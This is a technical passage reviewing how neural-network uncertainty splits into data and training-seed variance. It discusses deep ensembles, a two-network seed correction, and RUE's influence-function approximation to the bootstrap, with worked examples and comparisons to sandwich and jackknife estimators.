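They prove that the ratio of this estimate to the true mutual information approaches 1 as the data grow. The proof also shows how mutual information relates to variance. In large samples,

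$$I(x) \approx \frac12\sum_k \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat p_k(x)]}{p_k(x)},$$

so a given variance counts for more when the outcome is nearly certain. For two classes, a standard deviation of 5 percentage points gives 0.005 if the true probability is 50% and 0.026 if it is 95%.

The theorem holds only if some setting of the weights reproduces the true probabilities exactly (correct specification), no other setting does (identifiability), and there is plenty of data. Networks violate identifiability because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function. Jain and Bates concede that correct specification and identifiability both look doubtful for deep networks.

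They nevertheless present the theorem as part of a justification for deep ensembles, which it seems to support less than they suggest. If only one setting of the weights is right and training reliably finds the best fit, every seed leads to almost the same model. Training randomness is then negligible compared with data variability, and a deep ensemble's predictions would show almost no spread. The large seed effects in their experiments are a sign that real networks are far from meeting the theorem's conditions.

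### Measuring the two parts

Write $\hat p(D_b, s)$ for the prediction of a network trained on resampled data set $D_b$ with seed $s$. The estimator splits into

$$I_b = \underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_{D_b}\mathbb{E}_s\,\hat p\big) - \mathbb{E}_{D_b} H\big(\mathbb{E}_s\,\hat p\big)}_{\text{resampling term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D_b}\big[H(\mathbb{E}_s\,\hat p) - \mathbb{E}_s H(\hat p)\big]}_{\text{seed term}}.$$

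The resampling term measures how much predictions differ between data sets after averaging over seeds within each data set. The seed term measures how much predictions from different seeds disagree within each data set, averaged over data sets. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) had already split the variance of predictions this way.

Jain and Bates drew $B$ resampled data sets and trained $B$ networks with different seeds on each. They also trained an ordinary deep ensemble of $B$ networks on the original data. They used $B = 25$, which takes 650 networks per task, except on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), where they used $B = 10$. The other tasks were CIFAR-10, the ISIC collection of skin lesions (benign or malignant) and AG News (articles in four topics). They trained the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 classifiers from scratch and fine-tuned a small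 language model on AG News. For the skin lesions, they trained a small network on features from an existing image model.

For each task, they fitted a straight line through the origin relating each test input's resampling term to its seed term. The slope shows how large the resampling term is relative to the seed term. They also calculated the rank correlation between the seed term and the deep ensemble's estimate. The main runs used Dirichlet weights, and a second set used multinomial weights (the ordinary bootstrap) for every task except ImageNet.

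| Data set | Training examples | Slope, Dirichlet | Slope, multinomial | Rank correlation, Dirichlet | Rank correlation, multinomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.30 | – | 0.94 | – |
| AG News | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| ISIC | 900 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The seed term was larger in every case. The deep ensemble ranked inputs in nearly the same order as the seed term did, and its estimate was 84% to 98% of the seed term in the main runs.

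The slopes are rough estimates, and at least two things distort them. Very flexible networks may hardly react to Dirichlet weights, which would lower the slope and explain why the CIFAR-10 slope more than doubled with multinomial weights. Leftover seed variance raises the slope, because an average of 25 networks still contains 1/25 of that variance and the calculation counts it as data variability. This adds about 0.04 to a slope with 25 seeds and about 0.10 with ten, so the ImageNet figure should probably be nearer 0.20. Jain and Bates give no error bars, arguing that only the qualitative pattern matters and that repeating everything would take too much computation.

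### Joint effects of data and seed

The two terms add up to the total by construction, but data and seed don't act independently. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examined three sources of randomness in training: the initial weights, the order of the data, and random alterations to the training images. Varying any one of them alone produced as much variance as varying all three. Slightly changing a single initial weight led to disagreement on 7.0% to 7.5% of predictions in short runs, compared with about 8.5% for entirely different seeds.

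If one weight can do this, replacing some training examples while keeping the seed probably can too. The resulting change is a joint effect of the data and the seed. Jain and Bates count it in the seed term because averaging over seeds removes it. If they had averaged over data sets first, it would have counted as data variability. Averaging over seeds first is useful for deciding whether to train an ensemble, but it is also part of why the seed term dominates.

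Yen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators*, trained about 46,000 neural operators, networks that take a whole function as input and return another function, often as a fast substitute for a physics simulation. For each architecture, they saved 15 sets of initial weights and trained each on 50 data sets, so they could calculate the effects of the initial weights and the data separately, leaving joint effects in a remainder. The initial weights often explained the largest share of the variation in overall error, so the importance of seeds is not only due to the order of averaging.

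An average over test inputs can still be misleading for an individual input. Yen and colleagues tested whether an ensemble trained on a single data set, with only the initial weights varied, could estimate the error that 80% of networks would stay below. When the training functions were sampled at 75 or more points, the estimates for overall error were mostly within 10% of the true value. The estimates for individual test functions were much less reliable and depended on the ensemble's training data set.

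### One network and the average of several

Ensembling changes the balance between data and seeds. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, by Ziyi Huang, Henry Lam and Haofeng Zhang, states the relation for numerical predictions. Let $\sigma^2_{\text{data}}$ be the variance that remains after averaging over all seeds, and $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ the average variance between seeds on one data set. Then

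$$\mathrm{Var}[\text{one network}] = \sigma^2_{\text{data}} + \sigma^2_{\text{seed}}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\text{mean of } M] = \sigma^2_{\text{data}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{M}.$$

Averaging shrinks only the seed part.

When variation is small, mutual information is proportional to variance, and Jain and Bates's slopes are rough estimates of $\sigma^2_{\text{data}}/\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$. The next table gives the share of the variance that comes from the data, calculated by applying the formula to their Dirichlet slopes.

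| Data set | One network | Mean of 5 networks | Mean of 25 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 35% | 73% |
| ImageNet | 23% | 60% | 88% |
| AG News | 27% | 65% | 90% |
| ISIC | 40% | 77% | 94% |

With five networks, the usual size of a deep ensemble, data variability is already the larger part on three of the four data sets.

The spread between members of a deep ensemble estimates $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$, which describes a single network, but the user receives the mean of all the members. Adding members makes the mean more stable but does not change the expected spread.

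The spread can therefore be too large or too small as an estimate of the mean's variance. By the same rough calculation, $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ is about three times the variance of a five-network mean on CIFAR-10, and about 1.2 times on ISIC. In one of Sluijterman and colleagues' simulations, based on the Concrete data, the estimated variances were 6.0 from the data and 6.5 from the seed. The mean of five networks then has a variance of about 7.3, so the spread of 6.5 is slightly too small. As an estimate of a single network's variance, the spread is too small whenever the data contribute any variance.

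### More networks or more data

Jain and Bates suggest that practitioners who want less uncertain predictions may gain more from a bigger ensemble than from more data. This is reasonable for someone who now uses one network. Moving to five networks removes four fifths of the seed variance, which cuts the total variance by about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on ISIC. Someone who already uses five would gain less by moving to 25. That would halve the remaining variance on CIFAR-10 but reduce it by only about 19% on ISIC, and training and prediction would take five times as much computation.

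Lower variance didn't always improve the predictions. In Jain and Bates's experiments, ensembling raised accuracy from 83% to 89% on CIFAR-10 and from 55% to 59% on ImageNet, but accuracy on AG News stayed at 94% and the AUROC on ISIC stayed at 0.81.

The larger problem with the advice is that more data can reduce the seed term too. When Jain and Bates repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a quarter and a twentieth of the images, the slopes were 0.22 and 0.21, compared with 0.11 for all the images. Their theory implies that the resampling term should be inversely proportional to the amount of data. If so, twenty times as much data reduced the resampling term twentyfold and the seed term about tenfold. Jiménez and colleagues measured a decline in the seed term directly on artificial data, and explained that the starting point matters less when there are more examples to learn from. A large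 seed term may therefore be a sign of too little data. Better data can also help determine whether a classifier should rely on the lung or the drain, which training with another seed cannot do.

The relative size of the two sources also varies with the task. Sluijterman and colleagues simulated noisy targets for a large data set on protein structure and found that, with fewer than about 5,000 examples, noise in the targets contributed more variance than training randomness did. On CIFAR-10, training randomness contributed more even with 2,500 images. One likely reason is that labels for photographs contain little noise, whereas the protein experiment redrew noisy numerical targets every time.

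### Which part each method captures

Jiménez and colleagues argue that every common estimate of epistemic uncertainty is incomplete. They check a method by comparing it with a reference distribution, which they build by training networks with several seeds on each of many independent data sets. The variance of all the predictions measures how much a single network's prediction varies with the data and the seed.

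In their artificial example the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the targets are

$$y = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, x^4).$$

The curve oscillates quickly with almost no noise on the left, and is smooth with strong noise on the right. An ideal method would estimate high epistemic uncertainty on the left and high noise on the right. Jiménez and colleagues built the reference from 20 data sets with ten seeds each and compared eight methods with it. For four of these methods, the table shows the estimated epistemic variance and the average deviation of the predictions from the true curve.

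| Method | Variance, 100 examples | Variance, 500 examples | Deviation, 100 examples | Deviation, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.084 | 0.044 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.125 | 0.085 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.190 | 0.119 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.133 | 0.115 |

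The deep ensemble's variance was well below the reference, but removing data variability from the reference brought the two much closer together.

The bootstrapped ensemble's spread is more puzzling because it was no larger than the deep ensemble's, even though its members differ in both data and seed and it should therefore include both kinds of variation. Jiménez and colleagues point out that the bootstrap can only reuse existing examples and is approximate in small samples. These limits alone seem a weak explanation for a nearly sevenfold shortfall, and differences in training settings may have contributed.

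The Laplace approximation leaves out seed variation because it works from one trained network, but its variance estimate can still be large. With 100 examples, the estimate was about a hundred times the reference, which Jiménez and colleagues attribute to the model's failure to learn the curve. Influence functions applied to one trained network also leave out seed variation. In a small test by Jain and Bates, influence functions gave estimates about a tenth the size of those from Monte Carlo dropout.

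The researchers repeated the comparison on real data, predicting the duration of New York taxi trips. They divided 1.2 million trips into 100 sets and trained five networks on each. The sets shared no trips, so this avoided the bootstrap. The total variance averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the seeds. The ratio of data variance to seed variance was about 0.34, within the range Jain and Bates found for classifiers. A deep ensemble estimated the variance at 0.0083, close to the seed variance and about a third below the total.

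### Why bias looks like noise

Even the reference distribution would miss an error that all the networks share. When a network outputs both a mean $\hat f(x)$ and a noise variance $\hat\sigma^2(x)$, training favours the variance that best matches the squared errors around the mean. If the true curve is $f$ and the true noise variance is $\sigma^2$, the expected estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2(x)] = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2.$$

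The noise estimate includes the squared bias. At $x = 0.2$ in the artificial example, the true noise variance is 0.0016. If the smoothed curve missed the truth by 0.5 there, the estimate would be about 0.25, more than 150 times the true value.

The bias in these experiments was substantial. With 500 examples, the deep ensemble's average deviation from the true curve was 0.100, while its epistemic variance of 0.004 corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.063. More data reduced the spread in the difficult region without removing the bias, so the networks' predictions there clustered more tightly around a wrong curve.

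This is less of a problem for someone who only wants to know which predictions to distrust, because the total predicted variance, including noise, can still be high where the curve is wrong. But a score that uses only the epistemic part would miss the error, and a user who takes the noise estimate literally would wrongly conclude that a better model couldn't improve the prediction.

### Removing seed variation with a second network

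An ensemble needs many members to make the seed variance negligible, but Huang and colleagues show that under certain conditions two networks are enough to remove it completely. Their method relies on neural tangent kernel theory, in which a sufficiently wide network changes so little during training that it behaves like a linear model around its initial weights.

Let $s(x)$ be the output of the untrained network, $s(X)$ its outputs on all the training inputs, and $y$ the training targets. For a wide network trained with squared error and a small penalty for moving away from the initial weights, the trained prediction is

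$$\hat h(x) = s(x) + a(x)^\top\big(y - s(X)\big) = a(x)^\top y + \big[s(x) - a(x)^\top s(X)\big].$$

The vector $a(x)$ depends on the inputs, the architecture and the strength of the penalty, but not on the seed or the targets. The seed affects only the expression in square brackets, which doesn't contain the targets. The procedure uses both of these facts.

1. Train a network on the real data and keep a copy of its initial weights.
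2. Train a second network from the same initial weights on the same inputs, with every target set to zero.
3. Subtract the second network's prediction from the first's.

The second network has learned to output about zero at the training inputs, but between them it retains traces of its random start. These traces equal the expression in brackets, so subtracting them leaves $a(x)^\top y$, the average of infinitely many networks with different seeds. (Zero works as the target because the outputs of untrained networks average to zero under standard random initial weights. Otherwise, the average untrained output takes its place.)

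Huang and colleagues tested the correction on artificial data with 2 to 16 input variables and 128 to 1,024 examples. The corrected prediction had a lower average error than a deep ensemble of five in all 16 combinations. With two variables and 1,024 examples, the mean squared error was 0.000070 for one network, 0.000017 for the ensemble and 0.000009 for the corrected prediction. The setting favoured the correction because the targets contained hardly any noise and the seed accounted for most of the error.

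With the seed variation removed, differences between refits reflect only the data. One resample is enough for an interval, which takes four networks, a pair for the original data and a pair for the resample. But a 95% interval from one resample is wide, extending 12.7 estimated standard errors on each side, compared with about 2 when there are many resamples. In the experiments, 95% intervals from resampling contained the true value in 97% to 100% of repetitions, compared with 86% to 99% for Monte Carlo dropout. Huang and colleagues checked this at only one input, in the middle of the training range.

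These conditions are far from ordinary practice. The test networks had 32 units per hidden layer for every training example, or 32,768 units with 1,024 examples. The theory also assumes that the network processes the whole data set at every step until training converges, so the initial weights are the only source of randomness. Ordinary networks train on small random batches, and their internal features can change considerably. A second network trained on zeros is then not guaranteed to reproduce the first one's seed effect.

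## Approximating the bootstrap without retraining

RUE uses derivatives of the training loss to estimate how a trained network's weights would have changed if the training data had been drawn again. It needs neither repeated training nor a specially designed network. Its main tool is the influence function, a first-order estimate of how the fitted weights change when one training example counts for more or less.

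### From example weights to network weights

Schulam and Saria start from the bootstrap's weighted loss and add an optional penalty $R(\theta)$, usually on large network weights:

$$J(\theta; w) = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\ell_i(\theta) + R(\theta).$$

Here $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$. Ordinary training sets every example weight $w_i$ to 1, and a bootstrap sample uses random counts as the weights.

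Suppose training with all example weights equal to 1 has reached a minimum $\hat\theta$. The gradient of the total loss is zero there:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta) + \nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0.$$

If the example weights change, this equation no longer holds at $\hat\theta$, and the network weights must move to restore it. The implicit function theorem guarantees that they can, provided the loss has continuous second derivatives and its Hessian $H$ is invertible at $\hat\theta$. For small changes in $w$, there is then exactly one solution near $\hat\theta$, and it moves smoothly as $w$ changes. Call this solution $\phi(w)$. Differentiating the equation with respect to $w_i$ gives

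$$H\,\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial w_i} + \nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial\phi}{\partial w_i} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

This is the influence function of example $i$. The gradient gives the direction in which the example pushes the network weights, and the inverse Hessian determines how far they move. They move farther in directions where the loss curves less.

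Let $L$ be the matrix whose columns are the $n$ gradients $\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)$, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a vector of $n$ ones. Adding up the effects of all the changed example weights gives the central formula of RUE:

$$\theta^* = \hat\theta - H^{-1}L\,(w-\mathbf 1).$$

$H$ and $L$ are computed from the already trained network, so each new bootstrap sample needs only a new $w$ and a matrix multiplication. The full algorithm follows.

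1. Add a damping constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, $\tilde H = H + \lambda I$. The Hessian of a real network can have zero or negative eigenvalues, and damping makes it invertible.
2. Calculate $A = \tilde H^{-1}L$ and store it.
3. Draw the counts $w$ from a multinomial distribution, with $n$ draws from $n$ equally likely examples.
4. Set $\theta^* = \hat\theta - A(w-\mathbf 1)$.
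5. Run the network with weights $\theta^*$ on every test input and record the predictions.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are $b$ predictions for each test input. Their standard deviation is the reliability score.

The fifth step runs the actual network, so the algorithm linearises only the response of the network weights to the data.

The Hessian of a network with $d$ weights has $d^2$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $d^3$ operations. $L$ has $nd$ entries. A network with 13 inputs and one hidden layer of 50 units has 751 weights, so its Hessian has 564,001 entries and fits easily in memory.

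### A three-point example

A model with one weight makes it possible to check the approximation by hand. Let the model be $y = \theta x$, let the loss be half the squared error, and let the data be (1, 1.2), (2, 1.8) and (3, 3.3). The best fit is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{\sum_i x_i^2} = \frac{14.7}{14} = 1.05,$$

and the Hessian is $\sum_i x_i^2 = 14$. The gradient for each example is $(\hat\theta x_i - y_i)\,x_i$, which gives $-0.15$, $0.60$ and $-0.45$. They sum to zero, as they must at a minimum.

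Now suppose a bootstrap sample omits the first example, includes the second twice and the third once, so $w = (0, 2, 1)$. Then $w - \mathbf 1 = (-1, 1, 0)$, the changes add up to $0.15 + 0.60 = 0.75$, and RUE estimates

$$\theta^* = 1.05 - \frac{0.75}{14} = 0.996.$$

An exact refit gives $17.1/17 = 1.006$. RUE's estimate differs because it keeps the original curvature of 14, while the loss on the resampled data has a curvature of 17. With squared error and a linear model, this is the only source of error. The next table gives the results for four of the possible samples.

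| Counts $w$ | Curvature of the resampled loss | RUE | Exact refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 1) | 17 | 0.996 | 1.006 |
| (1, 0, 2) | 19 | 1.125 | 1.105 |
| (1, 2, 0) | 9 | 0.975 | 0.933 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 1.082 | 1.200 |

RUE overestimates the shift from 1.05 when the resample has more curvature than the original data, and underestimates it when the resample has less. It is least accurate in the last row, where three copies of the first example determine the slope only weakly, so the exact fit moves almost five times as far as RUE estimates.

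A formula can replace the random draws if the prediction also changes roughly linearly with the network weights. With $g(x)$ as the gradient of the prediction,

$$s^2(x) \approx g(x)^\top \tilde H^{-1}L\,\mathbb V[w]\,L^\top\tilde H^{-1}g(x).$$

Each multinomial count has variance $1-1/n$. Any two counts have covariance $-1/n$, because they must add up to $n$ and a higher count for one example leaves fewer draws for the others. In matrix form, $\mathbb V[w] = I - \mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top/n$. (The published proof has $n/n-1$ on the diagonal, presumably a slip.)

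Schulam and Saria drop the off-diagonal part on the grounds that $\mathbb V[w]$ approaches the identity matrix as $n$ grows. Each off-diagonal entry does shrink, but there are about $n^2$ of them, so their combined effect need not shrink. A better reason comes from multiplying out the middle of the formula:

$$L\,\mathbb V[w]\,L^\top = LL^\top - \frac1n (L\mathbf 1)(L\mathbf 1)^\top.$$

The vector $L\mathbf 1$ is the sum of the training gradients. At a minimum of an unpenalized loss, this sum is zero, so the second term is exactly zero for any $n$. With a penalty, the sum is $-\nabla R(\hat\theta)$, and stopping training early leaves a further remainder. In those cases, dropping the term is only an approximation.

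In the example, the squared gradients add up to $0.0225 + 0.36 + 0.2025 = 0.585$. For a prediction at $x = 4$, where $g = 4$, the variance is $16 \times 0.585/14^2 = 0.048$, so the score is 0.22. Refitting exactly for all 27 possible sequences of draws gives a score of 0.27. The approximation is about a fifth too small, mainly because it underestimates the large shifts in resamples with little curvature. With thousands of examples and only a few weights, resampling would hardly change the curvature, so the gap would be much smaller.

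### Inputs with high scores

For squared error and many other common losses, the gradient for a training example is its residual $r_i$ times the gradient of the prediction, $g(x_i)$. With half the squared error, $r_i$ is the prediction minus the target. The variance then becomes a sum over the training examples:

$$s^2(x) \approx \sum_{i=1}^n r_i^2\,k(x,x_i), \qquad k(x,x_i) = \big[g(x)^\top\tilde H^{-1}g(x_i)\big]^2.$$

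The function $k$, called a kernel, measures how similar a training example is to the test input under the model. Each training example contributes its squared error multiplied by this similarity.

At $x = 4$, the three training examples have similarities of 0.08, 0.33 and 0.73, and squared residuals of 0.0225, 0.09 and 0.0225. The third example is more similar to the test input than the second, but it accounts for 35% of the variance while the second accounts for 62%, because the line fits the second example worse. Poorly fitted training examples near the test input therefore raise the score.

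A shortage of similar examples also raises the score. If the data contained four copies of each example, the Hessian would be 56 and every similarity would fall to a sixteenth of its value. The sum would have four times as many terms, so the variance would fall to a quarter and the score would halve to 0.11.

Inputs that are similar in this sense can be far apart. For a line through the origin, a training example at $x = -3$ is exactly as informative about the prediction at $x = 4$ as one at $x = 3$, because both determine the slope equally well. Schulam and Saria give a similar example using a curve that rises and then levels off, where some training points have gradients more like those of distant points than those of closer ones.

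If a network memorises its training data so that every residual is zero, then $L$ is also zero, and the formula gives a score of zero for every input, including those on which equally good models disagree. With classifiers, the gradients only approach zero as the predicted probabilities approach certainty, but the score shrinks in the same way.

### The sandwich estimator and the infinitesimal jackknife

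Statisticians call the matrix $H^{-1}LL^\top H^{-1}$ the sandwich covariance estimator because $LL^\top$ sits between two copies of $H^{-1}$. They use it because it can still give a valid covariance when a model's assumptions about the noise are wrong, for instance when the model assumes the same amount everywhere. RUE in effect simulates this estimator, then calculates what it implies for each prediction.

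The Laplace approximation uses only $H^{-1}$, so it accounts for the amount of nearby data but not for how well the model fits them. In the three-point example, it gives a standard deviation of 1.07 at $x = 4$, about five times the RUE score. It is this large because treating half the squared error as a negative log likelihood (up to a constant) assumes a noise variance of 1, whereas the average squared residual here is 0.045. Setting the noise variance to 0.045 reduces the Laplace standard deviation to 0.23. RUE doesn't need this adjustment because its scale comes from the residuals.

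If the loss is a negative log likelihood and the model's noise assumptions are correct, $LL^\top$ and $H$ approach each other as the dataset grows, and the sandwich reduces to $H^{-1}$. A difference between the two scores, once both are scaled correctly, may therefore indicate that the noise is uneven or that the model misses part of the pattern.

The infinitesimal jackknife also leads to the sandwich formula when a model is fitted by minimising a smooth loss. In *The Infinitesimal Jackknife and Combinations of Models*, Ghosal, Zhou and Hooker (2022) describe this method as giving an example a tiny amount of extra weight, rather than leaving it out, and reducing the weights of the others so that the total stays the same. If $U_i(x)$ is the rate at which the prediction at $x$ responds to this change for example $i$, the variance estimate is $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i U_i(x)^2$.

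The derivative describes the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, and it can badly underestimate the effect of leaving out the whole example. In the three-point example, dropping the third point lowers the slope by 0.090, but the influence function estimates a drop of 0.032. The estimate is too small because it does not account for the loss of that point's curvature, which is 9 of the 14 units. At $x = 4$, the ordinary jackknife gives a standard error of 0.35, compared with 0.22 for the infinitesimal version.

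*General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2025) proves that the sandwich formula also equals the limit of a bootstrap with very mild resampling. Each example randomly gets a weight of $1-\epsilon$ or $1+\epsilon$, so $\epsilon = 1$ drops about half the examples and doubles the weight of the rest. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, the variance of the predictions divided by $\epsilon^2$ approaches the sandwich variance. The proof for the jackknife assumes only that training has converged to a local minimum where the Hessian is invertible and that the second derivatives are bounded, so the loss need not have a single lowest point.

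Schmitt and colleagues also note that the formula applies to anything calculated from the network's predictions. Suppose a network estimates a patient's chance of surviving one year, and a doctor raises that figure to the tenth power to estimate the chance of surviving ten. Replacing $g(x)$ with the gradient of the tenth power gives the uncertainty of the ten-year figure, and the matrix in the middle stays the same.

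### Detecting wrong predictions

Schulam and Saria tested whether RUE could identify a network's large errors on eight standard regression data sets, including ones on house prices, concrete strength and power plant output. They randomly split each data set into training and test examples twenty times. They trained on 90% of the examples in each of the four smaller sets and on about 600 examples from each of the four larger ones. The network always had one hidden layer of 50 units and was trained with a penalty on large weights.

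They trained one network per split and scored its predictions in four ways:

- RUE, with damping that raised the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian to at least 1.
- The Laplace approximation with the same damping, which also drew sets of network weights and measured the spread of the predictions.
- A kernel density estimate, which scored a test input as less reliable when there were few training inputs nearby. It did not use the network at all.
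- A one-step bootstrap, which took a single gradient step on each resampled data set in place of the inverse-Hessian update.

A prediction counted as wrong if its error exceeded a chosen tolerance. Schulam and Saria varied the tolerance from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the errors and calculated the AUROC at each value. RUE did better than the other three scores on most data sets and at most tolerances. It separated good predictions from bad ones well at every tolerance on the building energy-efficiency data. On the power-plant data, every AUROC was below 0.56, so all four scores were close to chance.

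The power-plant result may mean that the remaining errors were mostly noise of similar size across all inputs. No estimate of epistemic uncertainty can rank errors of that kind, however well it approximates the bootstrap.

The one-step bootstrap uses the same gradients and the same kind of resampling as RUE, so RUE's advantage over it in this test must come from the inverse Hessian. The advantage was slight, though, when Schulam and Saria turned the scores into predictive distributions and compared their likelihoods.

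It is less clear that the sandwich is better than the plain inverse Hessian. In *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, Lu, Ie and Sha (2020) tested both on classifiers, along with the inverse of $LL^\top$, and the plain inverse Hessian performed best. They tuned the spread of the network weights on held-out data, whereas Schulam and Saria used the Laplace covariance without tuning its scale. With an assumed noise variance of 1 and damping as described, the Laplace samples can move by about one unit along a flat direction, while RUE hardly moves there because the training gradients are small. Some of RUE's lead may therefore come from the poor scaling of the Laplace covariance.

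The experiment also suited RUE in other ways. The hidden units used softplus, a smooth activation function, so the second derivatives existed everywhere. The weight penalty made it harder for the network to fit every training example exactly. And the test evaluated ranking, so RUE could do well even if all its scores were too small.

### Networks without a smooth, unique minimum

Most networks fit the derivation's assumptions less well. ReLU, the most common activation function, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so it has a kink at zero. Different initial weights lead to different minima. Training usually stops before the gradient reaches zero, and the Hessian often has eigenvalues so small that inverting it magnifies numerical errors.

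Schulam and Saria allow for early stopping by letting the total gradient at $\hat\theta$ equal a constant $C$ that need not be zero. They then ask how the network weights must move to keep the gradient equal to $C$ when the example weights change. The algebra is the same, but the interpretation is weaker, since nothing in an actual training run would hold the gradient at $C$.

Ghosal and colleagues tested the infinitesimal jackknife on small networks with one hidden layer of 1 to 20 units. They simulated 200 data sets of 1,000 examples for each of three true functions: a constant, a sum of four inputs, and a curved function with an interaction between two inputs. They used the whole data set at every training step and trained long enough to reach a local minimum. For each test input, they counted how often a 95% interval contained the average prediction over the 200 data sets. The test did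 not measure bias, because the average prediction could be far from the true value.

Even so, they concluded that "the framework rapidly breaks down" for networks. Only networks with very few hidden units and smooth sigmoid activations gave valid results. With more sigmoid units, networks fitted to the two simpler functions had many units with outputs close to 0 or 1. This made the Hessian nearly singular, and coverage fell. The largest of these networks had just 161 weights. With ReLU networks, the intervals worked for the constant and linear functions but not for the curved one. Coverage was particularly poor when each training run began from new random weights, and fixing the initial weights improved it a good deal.

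A plausible explanation for the ReLU failure is that the derivative at $\hat\theta$ ignores changes in which hidden units are active for each training example. Each unit switches on at a boundary in the input space, and changing the network weights shifts that boundary past some examples. In a very small network this affects few examples, but with many units almost any change in the weights shifts a boundary past some example.

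These results are consistent with the error-detection experiment, because a high AUROC requires only a useful ranking, while 95% coverage requires a standard deviation of the right size at each input. The same paper found good coverage when it applied the infinitesimal jackknife to ensembles of decision trees, which involve no Hessian, so the problem seems to come from treating a network as a smooth function near one well-defined minimum.

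### Predictions of actual retraining

RUE can imitate the bootstrap only if influence functions predict how retraining would change the model's outputs. Researchers in training data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to its training examples, have tested this directly, usually with the linear datamodeling score. To compute it, they retrain the model on many random subsets of the training data, each often half the size of the full set. For each of many test inputs, they calculate the rank correlation between the retrained models' outputs and those the influence functions predicted, then average the correlations.

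*IMU* (2025), which uses influence functions to make models forget training data, describes an earlier study by Basu and colleagues in which influence estimates often failed to predict the effect of retraining. The estimates' accuracy depended heavily on the network's depth, width and regularisation.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, trace part of the problem to the inverse Hessian, which researchers have to approximate for large networks. With a more accurate approximation, they obtained correlations of around 0.5 in many settings, and often about 0.6 after averaging the influence estimates from several trained networks. For one convolutional network, the correlation rose from 0.25 with an approximation that needs less computation to 0.6 with the more accurate one and averaging.

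They also found that low-curvature directions were essential to good estimates. Damping affects those directions most, so raising every eigenvalue to at least 1, as in the RUE experiment, may discard some of the information that makes influence functions predictive.

A correlation of 0.5 leaves about three quarters of the variation between retrained models unexplained. Some of that variation is training randomness, which no method could predict from the data. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how to correct for it. If $\rho$ is the correlation with the true average over seeds, $\lambda$ is the seed variance divided by the data variance, and each subset has $R$ retrained networks, the expected correlation is

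$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

For a network trained on CIFAR-10, they estimate the ratio $\lambda$ (unrelated to damping) at 3.43. At that ratio, even a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with single retrained networks and 0.77 with averages of five.

Randomness explains much less of the shortfall for fine-tuned language models. For GPT-2, the ratio was 0.39, and influence estimates averaged over ten models scored 0.464 against averages of five retrained models. The correction raises this score only to about 0.48, so most of the remaining gap to 1 must come from the influence estimates themselves.

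Errors remain even when the loss has a single minimum. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, used a penalised logistic regression on small images of clothing, for which they could calculate the exact new minimum after giving one example more weight. The influence functions ranked the training examples less accurately as the added weight grew. A bootstrap sample changes the weights of nearly two thirds of the examples at once, each by at least 1. Many of these changes cancel out, but they are not the infinitesimal changes that influence functions assume.

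Li and colleagues also warn that methods may disagree because they measure different things, and not only because of approximation error. In the same regression, the rankings from the inverse Hessian and from a single gradient step were almost uncorrelated, even though both methods use legitimate definitions of an example's influence. Likewise, RUE estimates where the current network would settle if training continued on resampled data, whereas the ordinary bootstrap trains a new network from the beginning, which may reach an entirely different solution.

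The similarities behind the score can also be hard to interpret. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small GPT-2-type models on controlled selections of text. The examples that influence functions identified were relevant to the model's output on average, but did not always contain the linguistic feature or fact in question.

Correlations with retraining are only indirect evidence about RUE. They compare different training sets for the same test input and ignore the size of the predicted changes. RUE has to compare different test inputs, which requires the size of the changes at each one. A method could rank the training sets perfectly for every input and still score one input far too low relative to another.

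### The missing seed and the size of the score

RUE starts every approximated refit from the same trained network, so it leaves out training randomness. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates approximated 100 bootstrap refits of a small convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, changing only the weights of the last two fully connected layers. Their influence-based estimates were correlated with those from Monte Carlo dropout but only about a tenth the size. They suspect that the missing training randomness explains the difference in size.

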